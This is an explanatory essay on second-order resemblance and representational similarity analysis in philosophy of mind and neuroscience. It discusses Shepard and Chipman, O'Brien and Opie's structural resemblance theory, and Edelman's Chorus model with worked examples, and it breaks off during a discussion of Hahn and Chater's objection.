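# Second-order resemblance and representational similarity analysis as evidence of content

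## What is second-order resemblance?

Second-order resemblance is a match between the relations within one set of things and the relations within another. The distances between dots on a road map match the distances between towns, although a dot has almost nothing in common with a town. Some philosophers of mind and cognitive scientists think that states of a brain, or of an artificial neural network, represent the world in much the same way. On this view, no single state is like the thing it stands for, but the states differ from one another as the things do. Neuroscientists, and later machine-learning researchers, have developed tools that measure something close to this in recorded activity. The best known is representational similarity analysis (RSA). There is dispute over whether such a match is evidence of what the states mean, and the dispute depends on some definitions.

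### Vehicle, target and content

A representation has a vehicle, a target and a content. The vehicle is the physical state that does the representing. In a car's fuel gauge it is the position of the needle, and in a neural network it is usually a pattern of activity across a layer's units, which are roughly the network's counterparts of neurons. The target is what the system uses the vehicle to represent, which for the gauge is the fuel in the tank. The content is what the vehicle represents about the target, for instance that the tank is half full. If the needle sticks at the halfway mark and the tank empties, the target and content stay the same, but the content is now false. Content makes a vehicle accurate or inaccurate, so a theory of content has to allow for error.

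The oldest theory, which goes back to Aristotle, is that inner states represent things by resembling them. The simplest version relies on first-order resemblance, where vehicle and target share properties. A red patch on a paint chart stands for red, and a scale model has the same proportions as the bridge. Paintings and sculptures plausibly work this way, but brains don't, since the neurons that respond when someone looks at a ripe tomato are neither red nor round. Anyone who takes vehicles to be physical states in the head therefore needs some other relation.

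The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed a form of second-order resemblance in 1970. They argued that the inner state for a square need not be square, but should have a closer functional relation to the state for a rectangle than to the state for a green flash or the taste of a persimmon. They called this second-order isomorphism. The term is still used in neuroscience. In *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues describe RSA as a search for a second-order isomorphism in patterns of neural activity.

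Many philosophers now support the general idea. Artiga (2026) lists about ten defenders of the view that a mechanism becomes a clear case of representation partly by exploiting such correspondences, and quotes Gualtiero Piccinini, who in 2018 saw "an emerging consensus" that representation in cognitive explanation is structural. But that consensus, if it exists, concerns what makes a state a representation at all. Fewer philosophers hold that the correspondence also fixes what the state represents, and Artiga treats this as a separate thesis. Neuroscientists need this further thesis to read content off a similarity structure.

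### The definition

A system, for present purposes, is a set of objects together with relations that hold among them. Let V be a set of vehicles and O a set of other objects, each with its own relations. The two systems resemble each other at second order if, for at least some members of V and at least some of the relations among them, there is

- a one-to-one mapping f from vehicles to objects in O, and
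- a one-to-one mapping g from relations among vehicles to relations among objects in O,

such that whenever a relation r holds between vehicles v₁ and v₂, the relation g(r) holds between f(v₁) and f(v₂). The relations can be spatial, causal or of any other sort, and they can link more than two things at a time. The definition does not mention shared properties anywhere. It does not mention targets either: f pairs each vehicle with some object, and whether that object is what the vehicle represents is a further question.

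The words "at least some" make this a weak condition. A diagram of an underground railway meets it, because the stations appear in the same order along each printed line as along the track. The diagram does not preserve distance, since stations two centimetres apart on paper may be half a kilometre or three kilometres apart underground. A homomorphism is stronger, because it assigns an object to every vehicle and preserves every relation defined on the vehicles. The diagram is not a homomorphism if distance on paper is one of those relations. Isomorphism is the strongest condition. It pairs all the members of both sets one to one and preserves the relations in both directions, so the two systems have exactly the same relational organisation.

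Philosophers have often argued about isomorphism because it is the easiest case to reason about, but it is a poor model of a brain, which represents only some of the relations in a domain and distorts many of those. "Resemblance" is therefore a better word than Shepard and Chipman's "isomorphism" for what the theory requires.

### A worked example

A bimetallic strip consists of two bonded metals that expand by different amounts when heated, so the strip bends as the air warms. In an old-fashioned thermostat, this bending switches the heating on and off. Suppose that at 0, 10, 20 and 40 °C the strip has curvatures of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.8 in some fixed unit. These four curvatures are the vehicles. A curvature is neither hot nor cold, so it does not share the property it stands for. But the differences between curvatures are proportional to the differences between temperatures, as the first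 two columns of figures show.

| States compared | Difference in temperature (°C) | Difference in curvature | Difference in weight (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 20 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 1 and 4 | 40 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 10 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 30 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 3 and 4 | 20 | 0.4 | 2 |

For all six pairs, the difference in curvature is exactly 0.02 times the difference in temperature. This match holds because of how the strip is built. The curvatures are themselves more or less alike, so no one has to assign them an order. O'Brien and Opie (2004), in *Notes towards a structuralist theory of mental representation*, call this structural resemblance, as opposed to functional resemblance, in which causal relations among the vehicles sustain the match.

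The last column gives the differences among four parcels weighing 3, 4, 5 and 7 kg. The weights have the same spacing as the temperatures, so the curvatures match them just as exactly, at 0.2 units per kilogram. The table is therefore no better evidence that the curvatures represent air temperatures than that they represent parcel weights. Any other four things with this spacing, such as four points along a road or four dates in a calendar, would match equally well.

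Even if the domain is air temperature, second-order resemblance does not determine which temperature each strip stands for. Temperatures of 100, 110, 120 and 140 °C have the same pairwise differences as the original four, and so do 40, 30, 20 and 0 °C, in that order. In the second case, the most curved strip would stand for freezing air. Adding the direction of the differences does not rule this out, because the definition lets g pair "more curved than" with either "hotter than" or "colder than".

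Engineers know what a thermostat's strip represents because they know that warm air bends it and that the bent strip controls a heater. A list of differences does not include these facts about the vehicle's causes and effects. A theory that uses second-order resemblance to help fix content therefore needs something else to pick out the domain.

### The shapes of US states

Shepard and Chipman tested their idea on people's memory of the shapes of 15 US states. They asked participants to order all 105 pairs of states by how similar the two shapes are. In one condition participants saw only the states' names and had to rely on memory, and in another they saw the outlines. The two sets of judgments agreed closely, and both followed visible features of the shapes, such as how irregular or elongated a state is.

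This is good evidence that memory preserves relations among the shapes, since a state's printed name gives no information about its shape. It is much weaker evidence about the vehicles, because Shepard and Chipman compared one set of judgments with another and recorded no brain activity. The memory representations could have been picture-like, lists of features ("straight sides, one panhandle"), or something else, as long as they led to the same ordering.

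Geoffrey Hinton, writing on mental imagery, made a similar point about Shepard's later experiments on mental rotation. Reaction times in those experiments indicated that when people imagine an object turning, an internal state passes through intermediate stages that correspond to intermediate orientations of the object. Hinton observed, as Shepard himself recognised, that this correspondence does not demonstrate that the internal states are spatially isomorphic to the object. This is partly welcome to believers in second-order resemblance, because the theory was meant to leave the physical form of the vehicles open. But it also means that behaviour alone cannot confirm which physical relations among the vehicles, if any, mirror those among the represented objects.

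Another complaint is that second-order resemblance seems to imply a static picture of the mind. *Second order isomorphism*, a paper that reinterprets Shepard and Chipman, traces difficulties to the usual reading of internal representations as static. It proposes giving representations and their relations an active role, with units that carry out analogies. The definition above is static in this sense, because two systems can satisfy it whether or not any process uses the match.

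### Activation space

Researchers looking for second-order resemblance among neural vehicles need a way to describe relations among patterns of activity, and they usually use geometry. They assign each unit in a network its own axis, which measures the unit's activity. A layer's activation space therefore has as many dimensions as the layer has units, and each pattern of activity across the layer is a single point in that space.

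A layer of three units might respond to a picture of a cat with the activities (0.8, 0.2, 0.1), to a dog with (0.7, 0.3, 0.1) and to a lorry with (0.1, 0.1, 0.9). The straight-line distance between two of these responses is the square root of the summed squared differences between their activities. The cat and dog responses are close together, about 0.14 apart, while the lorry response is far from both, about 1.07 from the cat and 1.02 from the dog.

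Neuroscientists call the full set of such distances for a given set of stimuli the representational geometry of the layer or brain region. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, place it within an older tradition in neurophysiology, which holds that a population of neurons jointly represents a content through its pattern of activity. Despite the name, a representational geometry describes only activity. The three distances above would be the same even if nothing in the network represented cats, dogs or lorries.

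Distances stay the same when a system's units are reordered, and they can be compared across systems with different numbers of units. A researcher can therefore compare a brain with a computer model without first working out which neuron corresponds to which unit. RSA does this by putting each system's distances into a table, the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), and correlating the tables.

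Researchers can measure the activity of every unit in an artificial network and compute the geometry from it, but in a brain they have to estimate the geometry. Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte, in *When do measured representational distances reflect the neural representational geometry?*, point out that available measurements either sample a neural population sparsely or pool the activity of many neurons. An experimenter might record from 100 cells out of many millions in a cortical area. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole brain, but a single voxel, the smallest volume it resolves, averages over tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons and several seconds. A geometry reported for a brain region is therefore an estimate of the relations among vehicles, with distortions that depend on the method.

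### Three comparisons

A researcher can compare the distances among a system's vehicles with several things, and claims about "matching structure" often conflate these things.

The second set of relations can be relations in the world, which hold among the targets themselves and are measured independently of the system and any observer. The measure might be degrees of temperature, kilometres between cities, or the settings of the graphics program that generated a set of shapes. The earlier comparison of curvatures with temperatures was of this kind. A theory of content based on second-order resemblance calls for this kind of comparison because the theory is about how vehicles relate to what they represent.

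Another comparison is between vehicles and other vehicles. *Relating Population-Code Representations between Man, Monkey, and Computational Models* (Kriegeskorte, 2009) introduces RSA for this purpose, to test whether a model can explain a given population code and whether corresponding codes in humans and monkeys convey the same information. A match shows that two systems arrange their responses to the same stimuli in the same way, but it does not by itself show that they have the same targets. If we hang the four parcels in turn from a spring, the spring's four extensions will have the same relative spacing as the strip's four curvatures. The two devices then share a geometry, although one measures weight and the other temperature.

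The remaining comparison is with people's judgments. Charest, Kievit and colleagues (2014), in *Unique semantic space in the brain of each beholder predicts perceived similarity*, used fMRI to relate the geometry in individual brains to the similarities that people perceive among objects. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025) adapts Shepard and Chipman's design, using natural scenes instead of states. Participants judged how similar the scenes were, either from the images or from sentences describing them. Both sets of judgments predicted brain responses to the images in mid- and high-level visual regions. The study therefore records the vehicles, which the 1970 experiment did not, but it still compares them with the scenes only indirectly, through people's judgments.

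Researchers often use people's similarity judgments in place of physical measurements, with good reason. Temperature has a scale, but there is no agreed physical measure of how similar a cat is to a lorry, and two objects can be alike in size but not in use. Asking people is a sensible way to get numbers, but the comparison then depends partly on what those people happened to attend to.

Results of the second and third kind, which are what RSA usually delivers, do not together establish a result of the first kind. They would if every match were a perfect isomorphism, because two systems that are each isomorphic to a third are isomorphic to each other. Correlations do not guarantee this. Suppose a network's distances correlate at 0.7 with human judgments, and the judgments correlate at 0.7 with some measured relation among the objects. The lowest correlation these figures allow between the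 network and the objects is 0.7 × 0.7 − √((1 − 0.49)(1 − 0.49)) = −0.02, slightly below zero. Both correlations could therefore hold even if the vehicles did not match the world at all, and the only way to find out is to measure the objects and compare them with the network directly.

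## How do O'Brien and Opie derive content from structural resemblance?

The philosophers Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie think that second-order resemblance can explain both how inner states are organised and what they represent. Artiga cites only four works that use structural correspondence to explain content, and O'Brien and Opie's 2004 chapter is the earliest. Any such theory has to deal with the fact that a thermostat's curvatures match parcel weights just as well as they match temperatures. O'Brien and Opie's answer starts with what a representation does for the system that has it.

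### Why content needs an interpreter

The 2004 chapter starts from the American philosopher C. S. Peirce's idea that representation is a relation between a vehicle, an object (the target, in the terms used so far) and an interpreter. A weather map represents rain over Adelaide to someone who can read it. If no one could read or use the map, it would not represent anything, even though its ink would still have the same arrangement as the clouds.

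When someone reads a map, the interpretation is a thought in the reader's mind. Inner representations cannot be interpreted this way, because the thought would be another inner representation that needed its own interpretation, and so on without end. O'Brien and Opie therefore say that a system interprets an inner vehicle when the vehicle changes how the system is disposed to behave towards the object. For instance, a pattern of activity in a frog's visual system might make the frog readier to snap at a fly.

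This still leaves open which relation between vehicle and object gives the vehicle its content. The usual candidates are convention, causation and resemblance. Convention explains why the word "rain" means rain, but it cannot explain how thoughts get their content, because people must already have thoughts with content to set up a convention. First-order resemblance fails because neurons do not share the colours and shapes of what people see.

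Causal theories are more serious rivals. A simple one holds that a pattern in the frog's brain represents flies if flies reliably cause it. O'Brien and Opie object that this makes content useless for explaining behaviour. People explain what others do by citing the content of their mental states, as when they say that someone took an umbrella because she believed it was raining. If that is a real explanation, whatever gives a state its content should help determine what the state does. A state's causal history doesn't seem able to do this. Two identical keys open the same door even if one was made for a different door, because only a key's shape acts on the lock. Likewise, two physically identical patterns of neural activity will have the same effects on the muscles whatever caused them.

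A key opens a lock because the heights of its cuts match the positions of the pins. O'Brien and Opie want content to rest on a relation of this sort, which depends partly on the vehicle's own physical properties. In a later paper, O'Brien argues that the problem seems insoluble only because philosophers have treated representation as a relation between two things, vehicle and object, and have left out the interpreter.

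A causal theorist can object that resemblance faces the same problem. The match between a frog's neural patterns and flies is also a relation to something outside the brain, and the neurons downstream respond only to the patterns. That is true, but one side of the resemblance, the relations among the vehicles, is physically in the head. Changing those relations can change both the content and the behaviour, whereas on a causal theory a different causal history could change the content without changing the behaviour. The match also explains why the behaviour succeeds. A driver's map affects which turns she takes even if it is inaccurate, but its match with the roads explains why she arrives.

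Causal theorists can explain success too, since a state that reliably occurs when flies are near is a good guide to flies. The argument is therefore a reason to prefer resemblance, but it does not rule out causal theories.

### Structural and functional resemblance

Vehicles can mirror a domain through causal or non-causal relations among them. O'Brien and Opie (2001), in *Functional resemblance and the internalization of rules*, illustrate the causal kind with a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Their machine adds whole numbers, so if the tape holds the marks for 2 and 3, the machine eventually writes the mark for 5. The causal relations among the marks mirror the arithmetical relations among the numbers, and O'Brien and Opie call this functional resemblance. The marks could have any shape. An engineer could swap the mark for 5 with the mark for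 9 and adjust the machine to suit, without weakening the resemblance.

In structural resemblance, the physical relations among the vehicles mirror the relations among the things they represent. One bimetallic strip is more curved than another regardless of what the strips are connected to, and swapping two of the curvatures would disturb the order.

This distinction draws on an idea from the psychologist Stephen Palmer, who asked in 1978 whether the structure of a representing relation is inherent in it or imposed from outside. Suppose someone represents people's heights with lines, so that "longer than" stands for "taller than". If line A is longer than line B and B is longer than C, then A has to be longer than C, just as with heights. Suppose the person instead uses dots, with an arrow from each person's dot to the dot of everyone shorter. There can be arrows from A to B and from B to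 C without one from A to C, so whoever draws the diagram has to add that arrow by following a rule.

Both diagrams can carry the same information, and Palmer would call both functionally isomorphic to the heights. But only the lines are what he called naturally isomorphic to them, because "longer than" has the same inherent constraints as "taller than". Natural isomorphism is weaker than physical isomorphism, where a relation represents itself, as when height stands for height. O'Brien and Opie's structural resemblance is close to natural isomorphism, but it requires only some of the relations to match.

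If content is to explain behaviour, functional resemblance is a poor basis for it. The causal relations among the marks on the tape are part of how the machine behaves. If those relations give the marks their content, then explaining the machine's behaviour by that content is close to explaining the behaviour in terms of itself. Physical relations such as relative curvature avoid this circularity because they hold before any process acts on the vehicles.

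In 2001, though, O'Brien and Opie thought functional resemblance was enough for a system to represent rules. They used it to distinguish a computer simulation of the planets, which represents the laws of motion, from the planets themselves, which only obey them. They also applied it to human vision. When two pictures of an object in different positions alternate, people often see the object move between those positions along a geometrically simple path. O'Brien and Opie reasoned that causal relations among brain states mirror the constraints on these perceived motions. Because the perceived motions resemble possible motions of real objects, they concluded that the brain states resemble those real motions too.

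This argument is weak at both steps. O'Brien and Opie acknowledged that no one yet knew which brain processes produce the experience, so the first resemblance is an assumption. The second step works only if resemblance is transitive, and partial resemblance isn't, because brain states might share one set of relations with the experience while the experience shares a different set with real objects.

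### The face network

The 2004 chapter applies structural resemblance to a network that the computer scientist Garrison Cottrell trained to recognise faces. Its input layer, a grid of 64 × 64 units, takes in a greyscale photograph. A hidden layer (one between input and output) compresses the image into the activity of 80 units. Eight output units then indicate whether the picture shows a face, whether the person is male or female, and who it is.

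After training, faces and other scenes evoked patterns in different regions of the hidden layer's activation space. Within the region for faces, the patterns for men and women were largely separate, and the patterns for pictures of the same person clustered together. O'Brien and Opie take the hidden-layer patterns to be the vehicles. The physical differences among these patterns, which correspond to distances in activation space, are supposed to mirror the differences among faces.

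The clusters are weaker evidence for this than they look. Cottrell trained the network to give different outputs for men and women and for different people, so it had to separate their patterns somewhere before the output layer. The two clusters might therefore reflect the labels rather than how alike the faces are. Testing this would require comparing the distances inside each cluster with an independent measure of the faces, such as the distances between their features. A single network is also a narrow basis for a general theory. Townsend (2023) evaluates the theory more broadly by comparing the structural relations among representations across networks with differently configured parameters.

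In *Radical Connectionism*, O'Brien and Opie nonetheless extend the idea to abstract thought, which they believe consists of activation patterns and needs no inner language.

### Connection weights as vehicles

In the face network, the vehicles are activation patterns. *How do connectionist networks compute* (O'Brien and Opie, 2005) argues that the connection weights, the adjustable strengths of the links between units, are vehicles too. It defines a computation as a causal process whose course depends on the content of the vehicles involved. Activation patterns in a hidden layer can affect later layers, but they cannot explain how the input became those patterns, because they are the result of that step. The weights between the input and the hidden layer control that step. O'Brien and Opie think that if the weights represent nothing, the step is mere association and the network is not computing.

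The philosopher William Ramsey argued in 1997 that there is no reason to treat weights as representations. In a conventional program, a particular instruction controls a particular step, but a trained network's knowledge is spread across all its weights, so no weight stands for any particular piece of knowledge.

O'Brien and Opie replied with an analysis of networks that sort colours. The task came from Aarre Laakso and Cottrell, who used 523 reflectance spectra, measurements of how much light coloured surfaces reflect at each wavelength. Each spectrum has 61 values, one for every 5 nanometres from 400 to 700, and each value goes to its own input unit. The networks have three hidden units and five output units, one each for red, green, blue, yellow and purple.

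O'Brien and Opie trained 20 of these networks from different starting weights until they were almost 100% accurate. They then correlated the hidden-layer weights of every pair of networks (190 pairs). The correlations were scattered around an average of zero, so the weights of networks that did the same task had no simple relation to each other. Some of this may be due to how the units are numbered, since hidden unit 1 in one network may play the same role as hidden unit 3 in another.

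They next looked at what they call fan-ins. A fan-in is the list of weights on all the connections into one hidden unit. If the weights are w₁ to w₆₁ and the input values are x₁ to x₆₁, the unit's activity is its activation function applied to the dot product w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₁x₆₁. For this analysis O'Brien and Opie trained a series of networks on a smaller set of about 25 red, 25 green and 25 blue spectra. In the network they present as typical, each of the three fan-ins looked much like the average spectrum for one of the colours. The weights were relatively high at the wavelengths where that spectrum was high, and relatively low where it was low. O'Brien and Opie count this as structural resemblance, with the relative sizes of the weights as the physical relation that mirrors the spectrum.

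O'Brien and Opie describe each fan-in as a filter for inputs of a particular shape. A small example with three wavelength bands instead of 61 shows how far this is true. Fan-in P has weights of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 for long, medium and short wavelengths, and fan-in Q has weights of 0.9, −0.3 and −0.5.

| Card | Light reflected (long, medium, short) | Dot product with P | Dot product with Q |
|---|---|---|---|
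| Red | 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Blue | 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.23 | −0.37 |
| White | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 1.17 | 0.09 |

P closely resembles the red card's spectrum and gives a higher value for red than for blue. But it gives its highest value for white, because a dot product increases with the total amount of light as well as with similarity of shape. Q distinguishes red better, although its negative weights make it less like any real spectrum. Its weights still have the same order as the red card's values, so it resembles the spectrum at second order. Q works better than P because of its responses to the other cards, which its resemblance to red does not explain.

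The evidence that real fan-ins resemble the average spectra is also fairly weak. O'Brien and Opie compare the curves by eye in one example and give no measure of fit. Training by backpropagation would produce some resemblance anyway. It changes a hidden unit's fan-in by adding or subtracting multiples of the inputs, so the trained fan-in equals the starting weights plus a weighted sum of training spectra. Reflectance spectra are mostly smooth curves, so if the starting weights are small, the fan-ins will probably look smooth too, even in a network that sorts the same cards into arbitrary groups. Training such a network would have been a useful control.

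O'Brien and Opie conclude that weights and activation patterns both carry content but have different roles. The weights persist and resemble general features of the domain, such as the average red spectrum. They produce the activation patterns, which come and go with the input and affect other networks or the muscles.

### Is distance in activation space physical?

Distances in activation space can support structural resemblance only if they are more than part of a theorist's description. O'Brien and Opie accept that activation space is a mathematical device, but they point out that the patterns it describes are physical. In a brain, they would be patterns of neural firing. O'Brien and Opie conclude that the distances correspond to physical relations among the patterns.

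This is right about any one measure of distance, but there are many measures. Suppose two units respond to three stimuli with activities A = (0.2, 0.2), B = (0.8, 0.8) and C = (0.2, 0.6). By straight-line distance, A is closer to C (0.40) than to B (0.85). By angle, A is closer to B (0 degrees, because the two units are equally active in both patterns) than to C (about 27 degrees). Each measure is based on physical facts, the first on differences in activity and the second on ratios. The physics does not determine which of these relations represents. Plausibly, it is whichever relation affects the readout, the later process that takes the patterns as input, but then the theory needs facts about the readout as well as about the vehicles.

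Another problem is that a hidden layer has only one activation pattern at a time. While the network responds to a red card, the pattern for a green card does not exist, so the distance between the two patterns can't cause the response. This matters to O'Brien and Opie because they rejected causal theories for relying on facts that play no part in producing behaviour. The 2005 paper's partial answer is that the weights hold the whole structure at once, even though the patterns appear one after another. But the structure that O'Brien and Opie find in the weights resembles average spectra, and it is different from the set of distances among patterns that RSA measures.

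### What selects the target?

In the 2005 paper, the domain is the one on which someone trained the network. O'Brien's more general answer is that the system's dispositions determine the domain. A thermostat's strip switches a heater that warms the air, so its behaviour is directed at air temperature and not at parcels. Once the domain is fixed, second-order resemblance settles which temperature each curvature of the strip represents.

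This deals with the parcels, but it overstates how much resemblance contributes to the rest. The four curvatures still fit the temperatures in reverse order, or all shifted by 100 degrees. We have to know that the heater comes on when the strip is at the cold end of its range to exclude the reversed order, and we need a fixed point to exclude the shift. If something ties the curvature of 1.0 to 0 °C and the curvature of 1.8 to 40 °C, resemblance can supply the two values in between, 10 and 20 °C. Resemblance would contribute much more in a system with thousands of states, but facts about use or causes have to rule out some of the alternatives first.

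An independently chosen target does allow for error. Suppose rust stiffens the strip, so it bends only to 1.4 in air at 40 °C. The target is still the air in the room, but the content is now that the air is at 20 °C, which is false. Nestor (2017), in *Narrow Structuralism*, likewise distinguishes how a system applies a representation to a target from what determines the representation's content.

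O'Brien's condition is harder for the colour networks to meet. Their five output units do not control anything that acts on coloured surfaces, so the networks have no dispositions towards those surfaces. Only the researchers treat the outputs as colour names. On a strict reading, the networks' states have no target of their own, however well their structure matches the spectra. They would acquire one if the networks were part of a larger system, such as a robot that sorts the cards into boxes.

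### Plants

The philosopher Alex Morgan objected in 2014 that structural representations are not distinctively mental, because many systems without minds have them, including plants. In a plant's daily clock, the concentrations of certain proteins rise and fall over about 24 hours, so the relations among the clock's states mirror relations among times of day. The clock also changes how the plant behaves. For example, it prepares the leaves for light before dawn. The clock therefore appears to meet every condition that O'Brien and Opie set, because its physical structure mirrors a domain and affects the plant's behaviour towards that domain.

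Morgan allows that such states may be genuine representations, but he complains that they leave out what attracted psychologists to inner models. People can use inner models offline, as when someone remembers yesterday's dinner or imagines a room with the sofa moved. A theory that treats a memory and a plant's clock alike does not explain that ability.

O'Brien can probably accept this as far as content goes, since he accepts that a thermostat's strip represents temperature, and a theory of content does not also have to be a theory of minds. The objection is more damaging to the 2005 paper. There, O'Brien and Opie reject broader definitions of computation because they would cover nearly every physical system, whereas computation is supposed to distinguish intelligent systems from things like intestines and microwave ovens. If a plant's clock has content that shapes what the plant does, it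 computes by their definition too. They would then have to count plants as intelligent or add a further condition, perhaps the offline use that Morgan discusses.

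## How does Edelman's theory represent objects by their similarity to prototypes?

Edelman (1998), in *Representation is representation of similarities*, proposes a mechanism by which a visual system could come to mirror the relations among the shapes of objects, including objects it has never encountered. The journal printed it with 22 commentaries, and Edelman replied to 21 of them in the same issue. O'Brien and Opie looked for structural resemblance in already-trained networks and did not explain how a visual system could acquire it.

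Edelman thought that reconstructing an object's geometry from the image on the retina would be very hard for the brain and unnecessary, though many vision scientists at the time assumed the brain did this. People often misjudge the slope, curvature and size of the surfaces they see, but their judgments of how alike two shapes are agree well with each other and with the way experimenters constructed the shapes. We would expect this if the visual system preserves similarities among shapes rather than copying each one.

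### A chorus of prototypes

Edelman's model, Chorus, has a small number of modules. Each module is a network that learns to recognise one reference shape, or prototype, from several views. After training, it responds almost equally to every view of its prototype, and more weakly to other shapes the less they resemble the prototype. Any stimulus therefore evokes a list of responses, one per module, and this list is the vehicle that represents the stimulus's shape.

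An older model called Pandemonium also had many detectors working in parallel, but it kept only the identity of the one that responded most strongly. Chorus keeps all the responses, which Edelman compares to finding a position on a map from several landmarks.

Suppose that shapes vary in just two ways, so that each shape is a point in a plane. Edelman calls a space of this kind, which describes the objects themselves, the distal shape space. Let the prototypes be a cow at (0, 0), a tuna at (4, 0) and a car at (0, 4). If the modules have Gaussian (bell-shaped) tuning, then the response of module i to a shape x is

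rᵢ(x) = exp(−dᵢ² / 2σ²),

where dᵢ is the distance from x to prototype i, and σ sets how quickly the response falls off. The whole vector is r(x) = (r₁(x), r₂(x), r₃(x)). With σ = 2, a giraffe at (1, 0) and a manatee at (3, 1) give these responses:

| Stimulus | Squared distance to cow, tuna, car | Response of cow, tuna, car modules |
|---|---|---|
| Giraffe | 1, 9, 17 | 0.88, 0.32, 0.12 |
| Manatee | 10, 2, 18 | 0.29, 0.78, 0.11 |

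The two vectors are about 0.75 apart in the space of responses, which Edelman calls the proximal shape space. Each response also determines the shape's distance from that module's prototype in the original plane. The tuna module's response of 0.78 puts the manatee on a circle of radius 1.41 around the tuna, and the cow module's response of 0.29 puts it on a circle of radius 3.16 around the cow. The circles cross at (3, 1) and (3, −1). The manatee must be at (3, 1), because a shape at (3, −1) would evoke a response of only 0.01 from the car module.

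Edelman tested a version of Chorus with ten modules on images of objects it had not learned. It placed a giraffe among the other four-legged animals. It ranked a manatee as most similar to the tuna, then the cow, then an estate car. In a later test with 50 unfamiliar objects, Chorus was right about 85% of the time.

### When do similarities survive the mapping?

Edelman calls such a representation veridical, which ordinarily means true to the facts. He means only that the inner states resemble the shapes at second order, so that if a giraffe is more like a cow than like a manatee, its vector is also closer to the cow's than to the manatee's. The vector's three numbers alone would not be enough to draw the giraffe.

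For this to work, the mapping from shapes to responses must preserve every way in which the shapes vary. With only the cow and tuna modules, for instance, shapes at (3, 1) and (3, −1) would evoke identical responses. The modules must also respond more to changes of shape than to changes of viewpoint. Otherwise, the responses to two views of one giraffe might differ more than the responses to a giraffe and a cow.

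Preserving the order of all distances, however large, is a much stricter condition. Only shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale meet it, and the Gaussian modules don't. Shapes at (10, 10) and (14, 10) are nearly twice as far apart as the giraffe and the manatee, but their response vectors are almost identical because both shapes are so far from every prototype that all the responses are practically zero.

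Edelman therefore requires only that the order of distances be preserved locally, within a class of similar shapes. His argument that any smooth, invertible mapping does this, because it preserves the angles of small triangles, is wrong as stated. Suppose shape P is at (0, 0), Q is at (1.5, 0) and R is at (0, 1), and a mapping doubles the second coordinate. R is closer to P than Q is before the mapping (1 against 1.5) but further away after it (2 against 1.5), and the same reversal occurs however small the triangle is.

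In an appendix, Edelman relies on a weaker property, quasiconformality. A quasiconformal mapping turns a tiny sphere into an ellipsoid whose longest axis is at most q times its shortest. The mapping is certain to preserve the order of two small distances only if one is more than q times the other. If q is 2, for example, it may not preserve the order of two distances whose ratio is 1.5. The mathematics therefore gives more support to the claim that well-separated clusters survive than to the claim that fine differences do. Edelman and Duvdevani-Bar, in *Similarity, connectionism, and the problem of representation in vision*, argue that preserving the similarity ranking is enough for perfectly correct classification, because it keeps shapes clustered by their natural kinds. This is true if the ranking is fully preserved, but a smooth mapping does not guarantee that.

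### Cutzu and Edelman's animals

*Representation of Similarity in Three-Dimensional Object Discrimination* (Edelman, 1995) reports four early tests, with computer-generated shapes, of whether human vision preserves similarities among shapes. *Representation of Object Similarity in Human Vision* (Cutzu and Edelman, 1997) describes a larger set of experiments with three-dimensional, animal-like shapes. Seventy parameters specified each shape. Cutzu and Edelman chose the values so that the shapes formed a regular pattern, such as a cross, on a plane in the 70-dimensional parameter space.

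Participants saw only the rendered animals. In one task they judged the similarity of pairs. In another, delayed matching to sample, they decided after a pause whether a shape matched one they had just seen. A third task relied on long-term memory. Cutzu and Edelman combined response times and error rates into a measure of how similar people found each pair, since similar shapes are easier to confuse.

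They then used multidimensional scaling, which takes a table of similarities and places one point per object so that similar objects are close together. Their version relies only on the order of the similarities. If people's inner states preserve the similarities among the shapes, the resulting map should show the original pattern.

In the experiment with the cross, it did. Edelman reports two measures of fit, with chance levels from 100 random reorderings of the points.

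| Measure | People | Chance for people | Chorus-like model | Chance for model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of congruence (1 is perfect) | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is perfect) | 0.66 | 3.14 | 1.11 | 3.14 |

The coefficient of congruence compares the two sets of distances, and because distances are never negative, even unrelated patterns score highly. The Procrustes distance is more informative because it measures the mismatch that remains after one pattern is shifted, rotated, reflected and resized to fit the other as closely as possible. People's maps were far closer to the true pattern than chance on this measure. But a mirror image of the cross would have scored just as well, so the measure tests only the relations among the shapes.

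In computer simulations, distances between the raw images did not reveal the cross, so people were not simply comparing the pictures point by point. Cutzu and Edelman also moved each animal's parts to a common centre, which produced star-like nonsense objects. People's maps of these objects were consistently less accurate, so similarity of parts is not enough to explain the original result. Familiarity with animal-like bodies may have helped.

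The model's scores are less impressive than they look because its modules had learned the shapes at the corners of the cross, which makes the cross easy to recover by measuring distances from those corners. A stricter test would use prototypes chosen without regard to the pattern.

Like Shepard and Chipman's study of US states, the experiments do not measure the vehicles, although the parameters do give an independent measure of the shapes. Martin Jüttner noted in his commentary that, in his own experiments, quite different models had reproduced people's classifications about equally well. Edelman agreed that the similarity data do not single out Chorus. He preferred it because it is simple, can learn from examples and fits what was known about the brain.

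The neural evidence was suggestive but limited. Nikos Logothetis and colleagues had recorded from the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, an area involved in recognising objects, and found three cells that responded to a preferred object almost regardless of view. Another group had found cells whose responses fell steadily as the parameters of a flat pattern moved away from the cell's preferred values. Edelman predicted that the joint responses of several such cells would reveal an arrangement of three-dimensional shapes, but no one had yet shown this.

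### Who decides which shapes are similar?

Ulrike Hahn and Nick Chater objected that the "distal similarity" in the theory is not a feature of the world. Natural objects vary in endlessly many ways, including colour, outline, weight and distance from Pluto, and each choice of dimensions gives different similarities. Distance between parameters is a reasonable measure for laboratory shapes because experimenters used those parameters to make them, but natural objects such as cows and tuna were not made that way. Hahn and Chater concluded that Edelman was comparing two descriptions, the experimenter's and the participant's.

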